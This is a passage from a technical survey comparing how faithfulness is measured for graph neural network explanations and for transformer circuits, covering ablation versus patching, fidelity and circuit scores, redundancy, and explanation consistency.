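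Yu and colleagues also ran ACDC's circuits with zeros in place of patches. The IOI circuit gave the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. On factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, ACDC's circuit was right 0.1% of the time, while an edge-only circuit from DiscoGP was right 96.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues had reported noisy results when they set components to zero. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to an incomplete circuit rather than to zeroing itself.

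The similarity figures are inconclusive. The paired prompts share nearly all their words, so their activations should be similar, and patching is meant to leave what they share in place. A small difference between the activations can still hold everything that matters for the task. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 differ by about 9% of that length, which may be enough to encode a name.

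The accuracy figures are more informative, but they compare circuits built for different conditions. ACDC selected its edges while the rest of the model still supplied the grammar and setting of the sentence, and the test removed that information. DiscoGP used zeros in place of removed edges in both training and testing. The results show that ACDC's circuits can't do the task alone, but not that ACDC selected the wrong edges for telling one name from another. DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept every MLP block and more of the early heads, as one would expect if it also had to do the general processing that patching leaves intact.

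Gao and colleagues criticise patching, but they replace activations with averages, not zeros. In one of their Python tasks, the model has to recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair, so patching from one prompt in a pair to the other leaves the name intact and misses the part of the circuit that copies it to the final token. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary code does disturb the name. In their early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily, but the circuits were unsatisfying. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any value from the training distribution may replace an irrelevant activation.

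Part of the dispute may come from treating patching and ablation as two measures of the same quantity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that they can disagree even in a simple model. Suppose two components each add −0.5 to a score, and the model answers "no" because the total of −1 is negative. Setting either component to zero leaves a total of −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing either one with a value of +1, patched in from a prompt with the opposite answer, raises the total to +0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Neither component is therefore necessary by the ablation test, although patching either one is enough to change the answer.

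### Activations outside their normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of intervention methods commonly push a model's activations away from those it normally produces. Some of this divergence is harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the model produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism it does not normally use.

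*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that distance from normal activations can't separate the two cases, because both lie outside the usual range. There is also no ground truth, since nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

*reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score outputs in AI training, tries to classify divergence anyway. *reward-lens* (2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations. It then flags a patched activation $a$ if its Mahalanobis distance

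$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

exceeds 2, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance. A flagged activation counts as pernicious if patching it has an effect at least 10% as large as the original difference between the outputs.

Both thresholds are questionable. For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ averages $d$, so an ordinary activation with 64 dimensions has a distance of about 8, and a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything. A genuine cause would also produce a large effect. Checking each component separately can't catch the contradiction in the IOI example, because both numbers are normal and only their combination is unusual. Detecting that requires a joint distribution over components.

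Another option is to require that a circuit work for many replacements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful for every replacement the model could produce on a continuous range of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of replacement. But text is made of discrete tokens, so for a language model, most of a continuous range would be vectors that don't correspond to any text. The replacements may still contradict what the circuit computes from its own input, too.

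### Graph remedies in transformers

GraphMask's learned vector has a close counterpart in optimal ablation, which came four years later. Both can absorb whatever all the inputs share.

IBCircuit already uses noise in transformers, but doesn't scale it to preserve the variance of a component's output. With a gate of 0.5, that variance falls to half its normal value. Applying the square roots from NICE to the deviations from the mean would keep it constant. This would be a small change to test, though the results on molecules suggest checking whether the noise still separates important edges from random ones.

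Robust fidelity seems to have no direct counterpart in circuit evaluation, but researchers could easily build one by replacing random subsets of the edges outside the circuit and, in a separate test, random subsets of the edges inside it. A tenth of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 3,200, so the right proportion to replace might be much smaller than in graphs. Researchers could also adapt Zheng and colleagues' way of validating a score by damaging a known circuit step by step and checking that its score gets steadily worse.

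Retraining is less suitable because a circuit is a claim about the model's existing weights, and a fine-tuned model could rebuild the missing function in other heads. Gao and colleagues use a very limited form of retraining when they rescale and shift the logits after pruning.

Paired prompts supply a realistic substitute by hand, while D4Explainer and ProxyExplainer use generators. A learned generator that chooses replacement activations to fit the remaining ones appears to be untried. It couldn't remove a fact while staying consistent with other components that still carry it. In the IOI example, if the Duplicate Token Heads still signal a repeated name, the only consistent value for the Induction Heads is 1, which is their original value. Replacing both routes together would give 0 and 0, a combination that occurs on real prompts, but it would no longer test either route on its own.

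## Faithfulness scores and why they disagree

After choosing replacements for the removed edges, a researcher still has to express the comparison with the intact model as a number. Both fields have several such scores, most of them called "faithfulness" or "fidelity". They measure different properties, so the same subgraph can score well on one and badly on another.

### Scores for graph explanations

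Let $R$ be the explanation subgraph of a graph $G$, $G-R$ the rest of the graph, and $P(\hat y \mid \cdot)$ the GNN's probability for the class it predicts on the whole graph. The two basic scores, averaged over many graphs, are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid R)\big| \qquad\quad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(\hat y \mid G) - P(\hat y \mid G-R)\big|$$

Fidelity-minus keeps only the explanation, so a small value is good and indicates sufficiency. Fidelity-plus removes the explanation, so a large value is good and indicates necessity. (Robust fidelity changes how many edges each test removes.)

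Faithfulness scores have several variants. Zheng and colleagues keep the sign of each difference, so an explanation that makes the GNN more confident gets a negative Fidelity-minus, and opposite errors on two graphs can cancel. A cruder variant only checks whether the predicted class changes. In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues use the true label instead of the predicted class, so on graphs that the GNN misclassifies, their scores don't measure how well the explanation accounts for the GNN's prediction.

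Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combined the two scores into the characterisation score:

$$C = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}_-}}$$

The experiments used equal weights, which makes the score the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1-\mathrm{Fid}_-$. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so high sufficiency can't make up for low necessity. By this score, a simple gradient method did best on ten real datasets, while a method based on PageRank did best on the usual synthetic ones.

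Unfaithfulness compares the probabilities of all classes instead of just one. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write it as

$$U = 1 - \exp\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,P_{\text{expl}})\big)$$

where $P_{\text{orig}}$ is the GNN's output on the original graph and $P_{\text{expl}}$ its output on the explanation. It is 0 if the two outputs match and approaches 1 as they diverge. Like Fidelity-minus, it measures only sufficiency.

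Readers have to check each paper's formulas, because Fidelity-plus and Fidelity-minus are easy to confuse. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal describe Fidelity-plus as the effect of removing the explanation, but their formula for it keeps the explanation, and their formula for Fidelity-minus removes it. Taken literally, these formulas would give a perfect explanation a score of 0 on the usual characterisation score, which they also present. GInX-Eval puts the heading "Remove" above the formula that keeps the explanation.

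### Scores for circuits

For circuits, let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $S$ work normally and the rest are ablated. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use normalised faithfulness, which places the circuit on a scale from 0 (the empty circuit) to 1 (the full model). Their second score, completeness, places the rest of the model on the same scale:

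$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so its ideal value is 0, despite its name. Wang and colleagues originally used a stricter definition for the IOI circuit, which required the circuit and the full model to respond similarly whenever the same part of the circuit was removed from both.

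Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure necessity by patching the circuit itself with values from another prompt. They call the score "kill":

$$\text{Kill} = \frac{m(M)-m(M\setminus C)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

With the same type of ablation, kill is 1 minus completeness. The notation is also easy to misread here. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formulas, $\varnothing$ means that no components are patched, so it stands for the intact model, not the empty circuit.

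*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures minimality, or how small a circuit is, as the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, requiring each part of the circuit to make a clear difference in at least one test, possibly after other parts were removed.

Most discovery methods can produce circuits of many sizes. If $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model, the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues summarises the whole curve with two areas:

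$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk \qquad\quad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1-F(k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is better when lower.

| Test | Graph scores | Circuit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the selected part | Fidelity-minus, unfaithfulness | Normalised faithfulness |
| Remove the selected part | Fidelity-plus | Completeness, kill |
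| Combine both tests | Characterisation score | Usually two separate scores |
| Account for size | Sparsity (the share left out) | Minimality, CPR, CMD |

### One example, seven scores

Suppose a model chooses between two answers using two parts, A and B, that do almost the same job. In a GNN they could be an NO₂ group and an NH₂ group in the input, and in a transformer two heads that both copy the right name. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 with both parts, 0.90 with only one, and 0.50 with neither. The logit differences are 2.94, 2.20 and 0. If the explanation or circuit is A alone, the scores are as follows.

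| Score | Calculation | Value | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unfaithfulness | 1 − exp(−0.0167) | 0.017 | 0 |
| Fidelity-plus | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Characterisation score | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.95) | 0.095 | 1 |
| Normalised faithfulness | 2.20 / 2.94 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Completeness | 2.20 / 2.94 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Kill | (2.94 − 2.20) / 2.94 | 0.25 | 1 |

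A is nearly sufficient but not necessary, since B takes over when A is missing. A would seem an excellent explanation based on Fidelity-minus alone, but its characterisation score is close to the minimum.

The two sufficiency scores also disagree with each other. Fidelity-minus is nearly perfect but normalised faithfulness is only 0.75, although both are computed from the same outputs. They differ because fidelity-minus uses probabilities, which change little near 1 even as the logits used for normalised faithfulness keep growing.

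Normalised faithfulness, used to evaluate circuits, is stricter than fidelity-minus in one respect, because it subtracts the model's performance with an empty circuit. Fidelity-minus has no such baseline, so if a GNN gives a class a probability of 0.9 even on an empty graph, almost any explanation of a confident prediction for that class will look sufficient.

### Scores that aren't interchangeable

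Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the graph scores share one template. Each score changes part of the graph at random, measures how far the output moves, and takes the average. For sufficiency, the changes are outside the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d\big(P(\cdot \mid G),\,P(\cdot \mid G')\big)\big]$$

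Here $p_R$ determines which altered graphs $G'$ the test uses, and $d$ measures the distance between outputs. For instance, Unfaithfulness only zeroes the features outside $R$, whereas Fidelity-minus also deletes the edges there. Tests of necessity make changes inside the explanation instead.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two choices of $p_R$ can give scores for the same explanation that differ by as much as the distance $d$ allows. Suppose one test uses only altered graphs that leave the prediction unchanged, while another uses only a graph that also contains the explanation but gets a very different prediction. The explanation will look perfectly sufficient in the first test and almost entirely insufficient in the second. The choice of $d$ also matters. With more than two classes, probability can shift among the other classes while the predicted class's probability stays the same,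 and a score based only on the predicted class doesn't detect this.

They also compared three self-explaining designs on a synthetic dataset, using two versions of the sufficiency test. On familiar graphs, a design called LECI scored 81 to GSAT's 78 in one version, but 82 to GSAT's 84 in the other. The leader also changed on unfamiliar graphs. These reversals are weaker evidence than the proof, because scores varied across training runs by 1 to 3 points on familiar graphs and by more on unfamiliar ones.

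Fidelity-plus can fail to penalise irrelevant edges in an explanation. In a one-layer GNN applied to a chain of nodes, only the edge to the nearest neighbour can affect the first node's prediction. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same score as one containing the whole chain, because fidelity-plus removes the whole explanation, which cuts off the first node in both cases. Deleting each edge independently at random doesn't help, because the important edge is equally likely to be deleted whatever else the explanation contains.

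Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If only one edge matters and the test deletes one at random, it deletes that edge half the time in a two-edge explanation but only a tenth of the time in a ten-edge one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score from this test fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fidelity-plus rose from 18 to 21.

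Kill has the same weakness. It patches the whole circuit at once, so adding heads that do nothing for the task doesn't change the score. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of circuit size, or a test of each component like the one Wang and colleagues used.

### What a perfect score can mean

A GNN is injective if any change to the part of the graph it can reach changes its output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for such a GNN, a perfectly faithful explanation of a node's label is always the node's entire neighbourhood within reach, and a perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's label is always the whole graph. Two such GNNs with the same number of layers but completely different weights would therefore have the same perfect explanation, which would reveal nothing about either.

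The proof counts even tiny changes in the output, so it doesn't rule out small explanations that are nearly faithful. A similar limit probably applies to transformers, where most components affect the output at least slightly. The whole model always has a normalised faithfulness of 1, so researchers have to accept some error to get a small circuit. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

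The theorem need not apply to self-explainable GNNs, because their classifier is supposed to read only the selected subgraph. But the classifier often still receives information about the rest of the graph, for example when the extractor gives irrelevant edges small weights instead of zeros. Forcing exact zeros raised the faithfulness of one design, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on a dataset of drug molecules without reducing accuracy. The same change reduced GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with.

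### Faithfulness and generalisation

Some GNNs with the same two parts are designed to work on new kinds of graphs. Their extractor is meant to select the subgraph that determines the label everywhere, such as a toxic group that appears in both small and large molecules. Azzolin and colleagues point out that selecting the right subgraph isn't enough. If changes outside that subgraph still alter the prediction, the model depends on surroundings that may differ in the new graphs.

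They turn this into a bound on how much the model's average probability for the true label can change between familiar and new graphs:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[P(y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P(y \mid G)]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{edges}} + k_2\lambda_{\text{features}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big]$$

The first two terms measure how far the selected edges and features are from the right ones, and the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure how sensitive the model is to those differences. The last term is the lack of sufficiency. Each $\lambda$ adds up the values for old and new graphs. If all three are small, the model must behave similarly on old and new graphs, though it could be equally bad on both.

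In the experiments, higher combined scores for faithfulness and correct selection were associated with smaller changes in probability (correlation −0.83). This supports the theorem, but the comparison covers only three designs on three synthetic datasets, and the combined score doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal use generalisation to judge the explainers themselves. They run an explainer on an ordinary GNN and find the connected pattern that it highlights most often. Then they train a new GNN with a penalty that discourages it from using nodes outside this pattern, and test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for instance in molecular weight. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a GNN trained without the penalty:

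$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

They trained 11,200 models on four datasets, using four GNN designs and eight explainers. Guidance from the true explanations improved one design, GAT, in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and training range they tabulate. The gains ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% and averaged 3.8%. However, they report only the best of three test ranges for each combination, so a positive score doesn't mean guidance helped on all three. With another design, GIN, the same guidance reduced accuracy in two cases.

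The explainers did worse than the true explanations. On mutagenic molecules, most gave some improvement, but one gradient method reduced accuracy in two cases. On graphs with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere and so left no nodes for the penalty to act on.

The score also measures something different from faithfulness. If a GNN relies on a misleading feature of the training data, a faithful explanation should identify that feature, but training a new GNN to rely on it would hurt generalisation. An explanation could therefore score lower because it correctly identifies what the model relies on.

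Circuit researchers can test generalisation without training a new model, because a circuit applies to a whole task. They can run the circuit on unseen prompts, or on a different kind of prompt, as Rai and colleagues did with their task variants. A GNN explanation that covers only a single graph can't be tested this way.

### Averages that hide single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, where its scores ranged from below 0% to well above 100%. They argue that a good circuit should also have low variance, since otherwise the search may have picked a circuit whose very high scores offset its very low ones.

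Faithfulness also depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit's is 4 and 0.5, and an empty circuit's is 0 on both. Dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 1.10, but averaging the per-prompt scores, 1 and 5, gives 3. Arora and colleagues divide the averages, while *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the per-prompt scores. Under the second method, a circuit that scores 60% on nine prompts and 310% on a tenth reaches that paper's 85% target.

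Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. They traced the most extreme scores to division by a weak response from the model, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with weak responses than on other prompts.

Dividing by the model's response can produce an extreme score when that response is small, so an extreme score doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is broken. Averaging separate scores is also risky, because the prompts to which the model barely responds can dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on GPT-2's mistakes and avoided this division by counting how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer. Fidelity scores don't divide by the model's response either, so they can't become extreme in this way.

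### Size and values above 1

Published circuits can overshoot the model by a wide margin. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Two circuits in the larger model Gemma scored only 0.07 and 0.23. The three scores average 1.26, which looks respectable even though none of the circuits closely matches its model.

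Which method looks better can depend on the score, because overshoot improves CPR but worsens CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve model-task combinations from MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner had the better average CMD, at 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr.

Both areas also give little weight to small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand, because the step from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the step from 50% to 51%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps values at 1. In one comparison, the first ranking of components produced faithful circuits from the smallest sizes onwards, while the second produced none until about 1% of the model and then scored above 1.

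| Summary | Early ranking | Late ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.94 | 1.01 | Late |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.05 | Late |
| CRS (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.59 | Early |

Because CRS is capped, it gives a circuit at 3.48 the same credit as one at exactly 1, so it should be used alongside CMD rather than in place of it.

A circuit's size also depends on what counts as a component, so it means little unless the unit is stated. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons inside MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

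Graph researchers often compare explanations at a fixed size. *GraphFramEx* uses explanations of ten edges for its main ranking, and the survey by Yuan and colleagues compares methods at sparsity levels of 0.6 and 0.7. Plotting scores across a range of sizes is more informative, because the best method at ten edges may not be the best at five.

### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Even when two circuits are the same size, the one with the better faithfulness score can reproduce the model's answers less well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this misranking. They compared circuits from four discovery methods, including EAP-IG and ACDC, on four tasks in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then used 100 others to measure how often it gave the model's own answer or, for the Greater-Than task,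 a valid year.

With resampling ablation, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Logit and probability differences had similar problems. Across resampling, mean and zero ablation, all three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between scores does not guarantee that they favour the better circuit.

Most of these mistakes were small under resampling, reducing the share of matching answers by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points. Differences this small may partly reflect the choice of prompts. Rai and colleagues measured a related kind of noise and found that drawing a new set of 200 test prompts could shift the normalised faithfulness of a sequence-completion circuit by 2.8 to 7.5 points. Some disagreement is also inevitable because KL divergence compares whole distributions, while the other test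 considers only the chosen answer.

Geng and colleagues found larger losses when they made circuits by swapping components in and out of known circuits. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling but 53.4% under zero ablation, where the favoured circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average. Noise can't easily explain losses that large. But they still used resampling to judge which circuit was worse, so part of the result is a disagreement between two types of ablation.

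To find the cause, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the original and the held-out prompts. This supports their view that replacing signals disturbs the remaining components. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a similar search might also reverse many correct rankings. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rankings are fragile than that the restored rankings are correct.

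### Random subgraphs and other tasks

A faithfulness score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary subgraph of the same size would score. Graph researchers began comparing explainers with random baselines early. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues compared explainers with random edge scores and marked every result that was worse than random. Most methods usually did better than random, but some did worse on particular datasets. *GraphFramEx* also includes a random explainer.

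Circuit papers have started to include the same check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beats all of its random rivals. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, makes the comparison part of its standard evaluation. It reports how many standard deviations a circuit's score is above the random average:

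$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar y_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}}$$

Beating random edges is easy in a large model, since a small random set may not even contain an unbroken path from the relevant words to the output. *CircuitKIT* therefore also compares the circuit with one made from the largest weights. The edited circuits that Geng and colleagues used are even harder to beat, because they keep part of a working circuit.

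Random baselines also can't reveal whether a circuit is specific to its task. Removing heads that the model needs for almost everything will damage the task far more than removing random ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues test for this with a score called net, which takes the damage to the circuit's own task (capped at 1) and subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

$$\text{Net} = \min(1, \text{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \text{Kill}_j)$$

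where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of other tasks and $\text{Kill}_j$ is the damage to task $j$. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. Its net score was negative on three of the five, which means that removing those circuits did more damage to the other tasks, on average, than to the task they were supposed to explain.

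## Redundant parts and competing explanations

In the example with seven scores, part B alone would have received the same scores as part A. When two parts do the same job, either one is an equally good small explanation, and which one a search returns may depend only on the order in which it tests them.

### OR gates and AND gates

The simplest redundant system is an OR gate, $y = \max(a, b)$. Suppose both inputs are 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. Either input is enough by itself, so there are two minimal explanations, $a$ and $b$. In an AND gate, $y = \min(a, b)$, removing either input changes the output to 0, and the only sufficient explanation contains both.

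Testing the inputs one at a time is misleading in both cases. It suggests that neither input matters in the OR gate and that each accounts for the whole output of the AND gate. To measure what these tests miss, let $\delta_S$ be the change in the output after removing the set $S$. The interaction is the effect of removing both inputs minus the sum of the separate effects:

$$I(a,b) = \delta_{\{a,b\}} - \delta_{\{a\}} - \delta_{\{b\}}$$

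The interaction is $-1 - 0 - 0 = -1$ for the OR gate and $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$ for the AND gate. If the output is the average of the inputs, removing either one lowers the output by 0.5, and the interaction is 0.

| | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output without $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sets that keep the output at 1 | $a$; $b$ | $a$ and $b$ together | $a$ and $b$ together |
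| Smallest sets whose removal gives 0 | $a$ and $b$ together | $a$; $b$ | $a$ and $b$ together |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A two-input OR gate has two smallest sufficient sets but only one smallest set whose removal destroys the output. For an AND gate, these counts are reversed. A search for sufficiency and a search for necessity can therefore return different circuits for the same model, and both can be correct. The Shapley value, which SubgraphX uses to score subgraphs, gives each input 0.5 in both gates, so it can't distinguish a redundant input from an essential one.

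Circuit methods handle the OR gate in different ways. ACDC removes the first input it tests, since this doesn't change the output, and then has to keep the other. A learned mask with a size penalty also tends to keep one input, and which one may depend on the mask's starting values. Gradient methods need smooth formulas for the gates, such as $a + b - ab$ for OR and $ab$ for AND. At $a = b = 1$ the OR formula has zero slope in both inputs, so EAP gives them both a score of 0. EAP-IG averages the slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives both inputs a score of −0.5, the same as in the AND gate.

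### Interactions between edges

Tan and colleagues derive a formula for this interaction when two edges of a transformer feed the same input of one component. Let $u_0$ be that input on the clean prompt, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to it from corrupting each edge. Let $L(u)$ be the measure of the model's output when the component receives $u$ and everything after it runs normally. The interaction is then

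$$I = L(u_0 + d_1 + d_2) - L(u_0 + d_1) - L(u_0 + d_2) + L(u_0)$$

Now apply only a fraction $s$ of the first change and a fraction $r$ of the second. By the chain rule, the mixed second derivative of $L$ with respect to $s$ and $r$ is $d_1^\top H d_2$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at that point. Integrating over both fractions from 0 to 1 gives back the four terms above:

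$$I = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 d_1^\top H(u_0 + s\,d_1 + r\,d_2)\, d_2 \; ds\, dr$$

If the changes are small and the Hessian varies smoothly, $H$ stays close to its value $Q$ at the clean input, so

$$I \approx d_1^\top Q\, d_2$$

with an error of third order in the size of the changes. In the smooth OR gate, the entry of $Q$ that links the two inputs is −1 and each removal is a change of −1, so the formula gives $(-1)(-1)(-1) = -1$, as before.

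The second-order term depends on both messages at once, so separate edge scores can't represent it. If a method predicts the effect of removing a group of edges by adding their scores, it predicts an interaction of 0 for every pair. A ranking has a similar limitation, because two edges can have equal scores even if only one of them duplicates an edge already in the circuit. EAP leaves the second-order term out. EAP-IG can include some of it, but divides it among the scores of individual edges. Tan and colleagues instead train a GNN on the computation graph, so that one edge's score can depend on the features of other edges.

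The formula requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover every kind of redundancy. For example, $\max(a,b)$ has a kink where its inputs are equal, although the four-term definition still works there. Tan and colleagues also note that backup behaviour in transformers isn't a direct instance of their result. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among larger groups. If $y = \max(a, b, c)$ and the three inputs are equal, removing any two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is 0, but removing all three destroys the output. Testing every group is infeasible, since the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small form about 512 million pairs alone.

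### Graph explanations that change between runs

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences. A sentence labeled positive says that a film isn't going to win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" on its first run and "win academy awards" on a second run with the same graph.

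The second phrase is probably spurious, since it sounds positive only after the explainer removes the negation. Two runs could also disagree if both phrases were real evidence, as in an OR gate. Zhao and colleagues identify two sources of spurious explanations. A subgraph may preserve the prediction through different features from those the GNN used on the whole graph, or it may be out of distribution. The predicted label stays the same in both cases, so an explainer that checks only the label can't distinguish spurious explanations from real ones.

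Zhao and colleagues' remedy also compares the GNN's internal vectors, adding a loss that pulls those for the explanation towards those for the whole graph. The simplest version uses the ordinary distance between vectors. Others compare distances to a set of reference vectors, compare cluster membership, or use a learned estimate of mutual information. They report that the extra loss makes several explainers more faithful and more consistent.

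The OR gate suggests why this could work. Suppose an inner layer of the GNN records $a$ and $b$ separately before a later layer combines them. An explanation with only $a$ gives the right output, but the inner vector is (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The alignment loss penalises this difference, so it favours the single explanation that contains both inputs. That explanation is larger, and if every edge affected the GNN's vectors, only the whole graph would match exactly.

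A related requirement concerns small changes to the input. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, call an explanation stable if it stays similar when someone slightly alters a node's features or rewires a few of its edges without changing the prediction. They derive upper limits on instability for several explainers. For GraphMask, the limit is

$$\|z_{u'v} - z_{uv}\| \le \gamma\, \|q_{u'v} - q_{uv}\|$$

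where $z_{uv}$ is the gate on the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, $q_{uv}$ contains the GNN's vectors for the two nodes, and $u'$ is the altered version of $u$. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the weights of GraphMask's scoring network. The gates can therefore change a lot only if the GNN's own vectors do, or if $\gamma$ is large. This limit applies to a scoring network that has finished training, so it says nothing about whether training again from another random seed would give the same gates.

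On nine real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that gradient-based explainers did poorly on both faithfulness and stability. Random explanations, especially random edges, were about as faithful as the established explainers and sometimes more so. One possible reason is redundancy. If many subgraphs support the same prediction, a random one has a fair chance of supporting it too. Another possible reason is that the faithfulness score can't distinguish good explanations from random ones.

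### Explanations of explanations

Another consistency check is to run a self-explainable GNN's extractor again on the subgraph it has just selected. If that subgraph contains the evidence for the prediction, the extractor should select the same edges again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why it often doesn't. They compared the edge scores from the two passes in four GNN designs, using a synthetic dataset with known explanations. The scores of the important edges hardly changed, and most of the large changes were in a subset of the unimportant edges.

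The immediate cause is message passing, which makes a node's vector depend on the surrounding edges. The extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its two nodes, so masking the surrounding edges can change the score. To explain why only some edges react, Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some edges a stable signal to be kept and others a stable signal to be dropped. The remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on the edges around them.

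They tested this idea by correlating each edge's change in score with the average change of its neighbours. Under a weak size penalty, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones. Under a very strong penalty, it was as high or higher for important edges, while accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. This fits the proposal that a small enough budget forces the model to give up even its stable signals, although correlations can't show that such signals exist.

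Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changed between passes. If $m$ is the edge's first score and $\Delta$ the size of its change, the new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\,m\big)$$

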